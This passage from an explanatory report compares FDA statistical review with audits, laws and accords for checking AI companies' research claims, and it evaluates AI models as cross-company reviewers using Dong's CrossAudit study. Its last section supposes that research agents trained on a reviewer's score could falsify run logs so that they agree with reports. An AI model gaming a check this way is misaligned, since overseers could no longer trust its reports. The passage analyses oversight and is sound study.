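Statistical reviewers work for the government. A sponsor doesn't choose its reviewer and can't replace one who asks awkward questions, and ethics rules generally keep reviewers from owning shares in drug companies. The sponsor can't overrule reviewers either, though their superiors can, as Massie's did over aducanumab.

The agency's funding is less independent than its staff. A sponsor pays more than $4 million to submit an application with clinical data, and industry fees fund most of the FDA's work on human drugs. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says the fees give the agency enough resources for its reviews. But the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay, which AI Now thinks significantly weakens the agency's power. The report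 also calls the movement of staff between the agency and industry an endemic problem.

The fee a sponsor pays is the same whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug, so it doesn't reward approval. The fees probably affect the speed of a review more than its outcome, because Congress renews them every five years after the agency and the industry have negotiated the review deadlines. Working for the government protects reviewers from sponsors but not from politicians, as the staff cuts of 2025 showed.

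### Who can look inside an AI company

Illinois, California, the European Union, the White House and the developers themselves have all arranged for outsiders to examine AI companies. The table compares these arrangements with FDA review.

| Arrangement | What the outsider checks | Raw research records | Rerunning experiments | Publishing a dissent | Stopping anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA statistical review | Whether a drug works | Yes | Analyses, but not trials | Yes, if the FDA approves the drug | The agency can refuse approval |
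| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Compliance with safety duties | If the audit needs them | No stated right | Through the developer, with redactions | No |
| California's registered auditors | Compliance with state law | If the client agrees | If the client agrees | If the client agrees | No |
| EU AI Act | Models on the market | Documents and source code, on demand | Tests of the model | Subject to confidentiality rules | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
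| White House accord | Safety controls | Not specified | Not specified | Reports go to the company's board | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | No |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares Illinois's SB 315 with the laws of California and New York, and finds that only Illinois requires annual independent audits. From 1 January 2028, auditors will check whether large developers follow the state's rules on managing *catastrophic risk*. The enacted law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers must give auditors all the materials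 reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish.

Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a bill that the Illinois Senate passed, a developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and demand confidentiality. The auditor's report has to describe any material departures from the rules. The developer then has 30 days to publish a copy, and the auditor has no separate right to publish. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the published copy if it describes what it removed and why.

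This auditor would resemble an FDA inspector more than a statistical reviewer, because it would check whether a developer followed its own safety procedures. Suppose a developer promises to test each model for the ability to help make biological weapons. The auditor could confirm that the developer ran the test, but would have no clear duty to decide whether the result supports the developer's conclusion. The audit would not normally cover a paper about a better training method.

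One clause in the Senate's bill comes closer to covering research claims, because it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit covers that duty too, so an auditor might ask for the logs if a developer announced that its agents had found a model safe. But the clause exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A statistical reviewer also looks for honest mistakes, which are probably more common than lies.

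The penalties in the Senate's bill are small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The bill defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the first penalty would be less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. The bill forbids tying the payment to the results and bars either party from having a financial interest in the other, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient.

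California has concentrated on regulating the auditors. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed two laws in September 2026. One covers how outside organisations may assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. According to a legislative digest that CalMatters published before the signing, registered auditors may not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing, and the state can remove auditors from the registry for breaking the rules. The risk of removal gives auditors a reason not to simply please their clients. But the registry does not require developers to hire an auditor, so a developer can still decide what an auditor sees.

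The European Union has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, have independent experts test a model, and ask for access to source code. If necessary, it can require the developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and it can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that refuses to cooperate could therefore lose sales, as a drug sponsor would. But the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it excludes much of what research agents do inside companies.

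The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promises to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether its controls and monitoring are "operating as intended". A committee of the company's board receives the auditor's reports.

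Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and decide how hard the test will be. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that a new government "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

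The developers' own pledges could give outsiders a closer look at research. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic give some idea of what this could achieve, even with heavy redactions.

METR's investigation examined claims about research, which the state audits and the accord mostly do not cover. But METR had no power to demand access, and it can return only if Anthropic agrees. The European Commission can demand access, but it has no general duty to check whether a developer's research findings are true. None of these arrangements combines an FDA reviewer's authority with the task of checking whether findings are correct.

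### Making companies produce information

AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and thinks the FDA's methods suit finished applications better than the general models underneath them, because nobody can list those models' possible harms in advance. The main lesson it draws from the FDA is that regulation can lead companies to produce information. Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised AI Now on the project, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

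The public gains the FDA's analysis as well as the companies' evidence. AI Now Institute points out that the agency analyses the data independently and sometimes challenges the company's conclusions, as it did with CLASS. AI Now wants AI companies to keep better records of how they build and test their systems. Outside auditors could then check more of the work, and investigators would have evidence if something went wrong.

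This argument needs a change for AI research because AI developers already run thousands of experiments, whereas many drug companies before 1962 had little reason to run good trials. A legal duty would help mainly by making developers keep the logs and show them to a reviewer. It might also improve the experiments, because developers have less reason to report only their best attempt if they expect someone to read the discarded ones.

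AI Now thinks the FDA can demand so much because it controls entry to the market, and it sees no comparable control over AI companies. Research findings probably shouldn't be subject to such control, since a law requiring permission to publish would be censorship. But a regulator, a customer or an insurer could refuse to rely on a developer's safety claim until an independent reviewer had read the logs. In medicine, doctors and insurers act as what AI Now calls a second line of defence, as Medicare did with Aduhelm. AI Now finds such relationships much less developed in AI, where small companies often depend on the large ones whose products they would need to question.

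AI Now acknowledges that better documentation could make development slower and more expensive, and that startups may fear giving larger rivals useful information. It suggests publishing enough for outsiders to check an assessment, but not necessarily everything a company submits. The FDA has long worked this way, although Persaud and colleagues' experience with the Diclegis data shows that this can make independent reanalysis difficult.

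### The case against an FDA for AI

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff soon softened Hassett's remarks. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in response, argues that the FDA's caution has killed many people.

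The essay's main example is beta blockers. The FDA approved propranolol three years after it became available in Europe and took years more to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials get the blame when an approved drug harms someone, but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting. According to the essay, an AI agency would have the same incentives, with wider effects, because delaying a general-purpose model could hold back medicine, computer security and many other fields at once.

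Delay is a real danger, as the dispute over carvedilol showed, but that objection is about permission to sell a product. A developer can keep using a new training method while a reviewer reads the logs, so checking a research claim need not delay anything. Delay is likely only when someone must confirm a safety claim before the developer may use a model. According to the essay, AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, so even a short wait would use up a good part of that time.

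The reviewer's incentives would also depend on who employs them. A government official might be too cautious, for the reasons in the essay. An auditor hired by the developer is more likely to be too lenient, because the developer can easily replace an auditor who causes trouble.

The essay's second objection is that regulation favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive a delay, over startups, university laboratories and people who share their models freely. Illinois avoids much of this with its revenue threshold. Saving run logs should also take fairly little work, because the software that runs an agent can record them automatically. Answering a reviewer's questions for several weeks would be much harder for a laboratory with ten employees than for OpenAI, so a reviewer might reasonably ask less of small laboratories.

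The essay argues that requiring approval for tools that generate speech could violate the US Constitution. AI Now lists First Amendment challenges among the questions that any approval scheme would have to answer. Requiring companies to show records to a reviewer is less restrictive than banning publication, but companies might challenge that requirement too. The essay argues for voluntary testing, common standards and information sharing instead. These could begin quickly, but a developer with weak results could decline to take part.

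### AI models as reviewers

There may be too few reviewers, whatever authority they have. Jessica Hullman of Northwestern University describes the growth in submissions in a blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*. ACL, a set of conferences on language technology, received more than 17,000 papers in its latest round, up from about 10,000 in the previous one. The machine-learning journal TMLR used to receive 500 papers about every 60 days and now receives that many in 19. AI models could read all of these papers, but a developer's own model would hardly be an independent reviewer of that developer's research.

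*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports tests of CrossAudit, a system that requires the reviewing model to come from a different company than the model that did the work. Dong is the only author, but an AI agent designed and ran the studies, and AI models made every rating. The main results are more trustworthy than the AI's role may suggest, because they depend on whether programs passed tests rather than on any model's opinion.

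In the first study, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 twice wrote short programs for 540 problems. A program counted as defective if it passed the tests Haiku could see but failed a hidden set. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read 110 defective programs and 150 correct ones eight times each, without seeing the hidden tests. A single reading caught 10.7 percent of the defective programs on average. All eight together caught 30 percent but also flagged 16 percent of the correct ones. The defective programs were unusually hard cases because they had already passed one set of tests, so Terra would probably catch a larger share of ordinary bugs.

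Haiku produced 1,020 programs that passed the visible tests. The table applies Terra's rates to all of them.

| Programs | Flagged in eight readings | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 110 defective | 33 | 77 |
| 910 correct | 146 | 764 |

Fewer than one in five flags would be right, so people would have to sort through 179 flags to find 33 defective programs. Programs without a flag wouldn't be much safer than average either, since 9.2 percent of those Terra left unflagged were defective, compared with 10.8 percent of all the programs. Some of the misses may be due to unclear instructions. Reviewers from three model families never flagged 57 of the defective programs, and for 44 of these, two AI raters judged that the instructions left open what the program should do.

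Dong's study doesn't establish that a model from another company is a better reviewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from Haiku's own maker, caught about 4 percent of the defective programs and flagged 3 percent of the correct ones. But these figures include only faults that the reviewer considered serious enough to block the program. When Dong counted every fault, Sonnet flagged 59 percent of the defective programs and Terra 35 percent, though Sonnet also flagged more of the correct ones. The two models also ran with different settings, which made Terra's answers vary more between readings. Hossain and colleagues also found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

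The reviewer's instructions greatly affected how many defective programs it flagged. In a smaller comparison of 56 defective programs, Dong added one sentence telling Terra to look for what the visible tests did not cover, and the number it flagged in a single reading rose from 10 to 25. Flags on correct programs seemed to rise too, though that could have been chance. A developer that ran its own AI reviewer could therefore try several sets of instructions and keep the most lenient. An independent reviewer needs to control both the instructions and the choice of model, and should fix them before seeing the work.

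Dong also tested CrossAudit on 74 reports of scientific results that contained deliberate errors. In 49, the report, the results file and the run log disagreed somewhere. In the other 25, the same false number appeared in all three. An ordinary program that traced each number to its source caught all 49 inconsistencies and none of the 25 consistent errors. The AI reviewer caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code, though in two cases its own calculation was wrong. It also flagged 12 of 74 other reports that were supposed to be sound, and 8 of the 12 had real flaws that the study's designers had overlooked.

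FDA inspectors visit hospitals partly to catch consistent errors like these. For AI research, the closest equivalent is to run the experiment again. The AI reviewer's hand calculations can replace a rerun only for small examples. In a third study, the reviewer missed all 20 data tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which Dong had shuffled the column to be predicted.

### When a check becomes a target

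In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) worries about what happens once authors know which checks an AI reviewer will run. She separates two uses of automated review. *Integrity filtering* looks for basic failures, such as fake citations, plagiarism or missing code, and she thinks current AI systems do this well. *Epistemic filtering* judges the quality of research by signs such as preregistration, statistical significance or a result that survives many changes to the analysis. She examined 23 recent papers that linked machine-detectable signs to research quality, and found that they often blurred the two uses.

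These signs can mislead an automated reviewer. A method that works on ten datasets may be good, or all ten may have leaked the same answers into its training. Authors who need a high score will also work on whatever the reviewer measures and neglect the rest, such as a better theory. Hullman thinks no automated reviewer can fully avoid this problem.

Research agents could make the problem worse, because developers can train them directly on a reviewer's score. An agent that had to pass CrossAudit's tracing check would learn to make its report agree with its log, which it could do by correcting the report or by falsifying the log. Dong acknowledges that publishing the system's weaknesses could help someone fabricate results consistently.

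Hullman would let AI review research, but she wants the people who build the tools to state what each check is supposed to reveal, under which assumptions, and how it should affect a decision. The last requirement matters because an automatic filter might have rejected Diclegis for failing a sensitivity analysis, while the FDA's reviewers treated that result as one piece of evidence among several.
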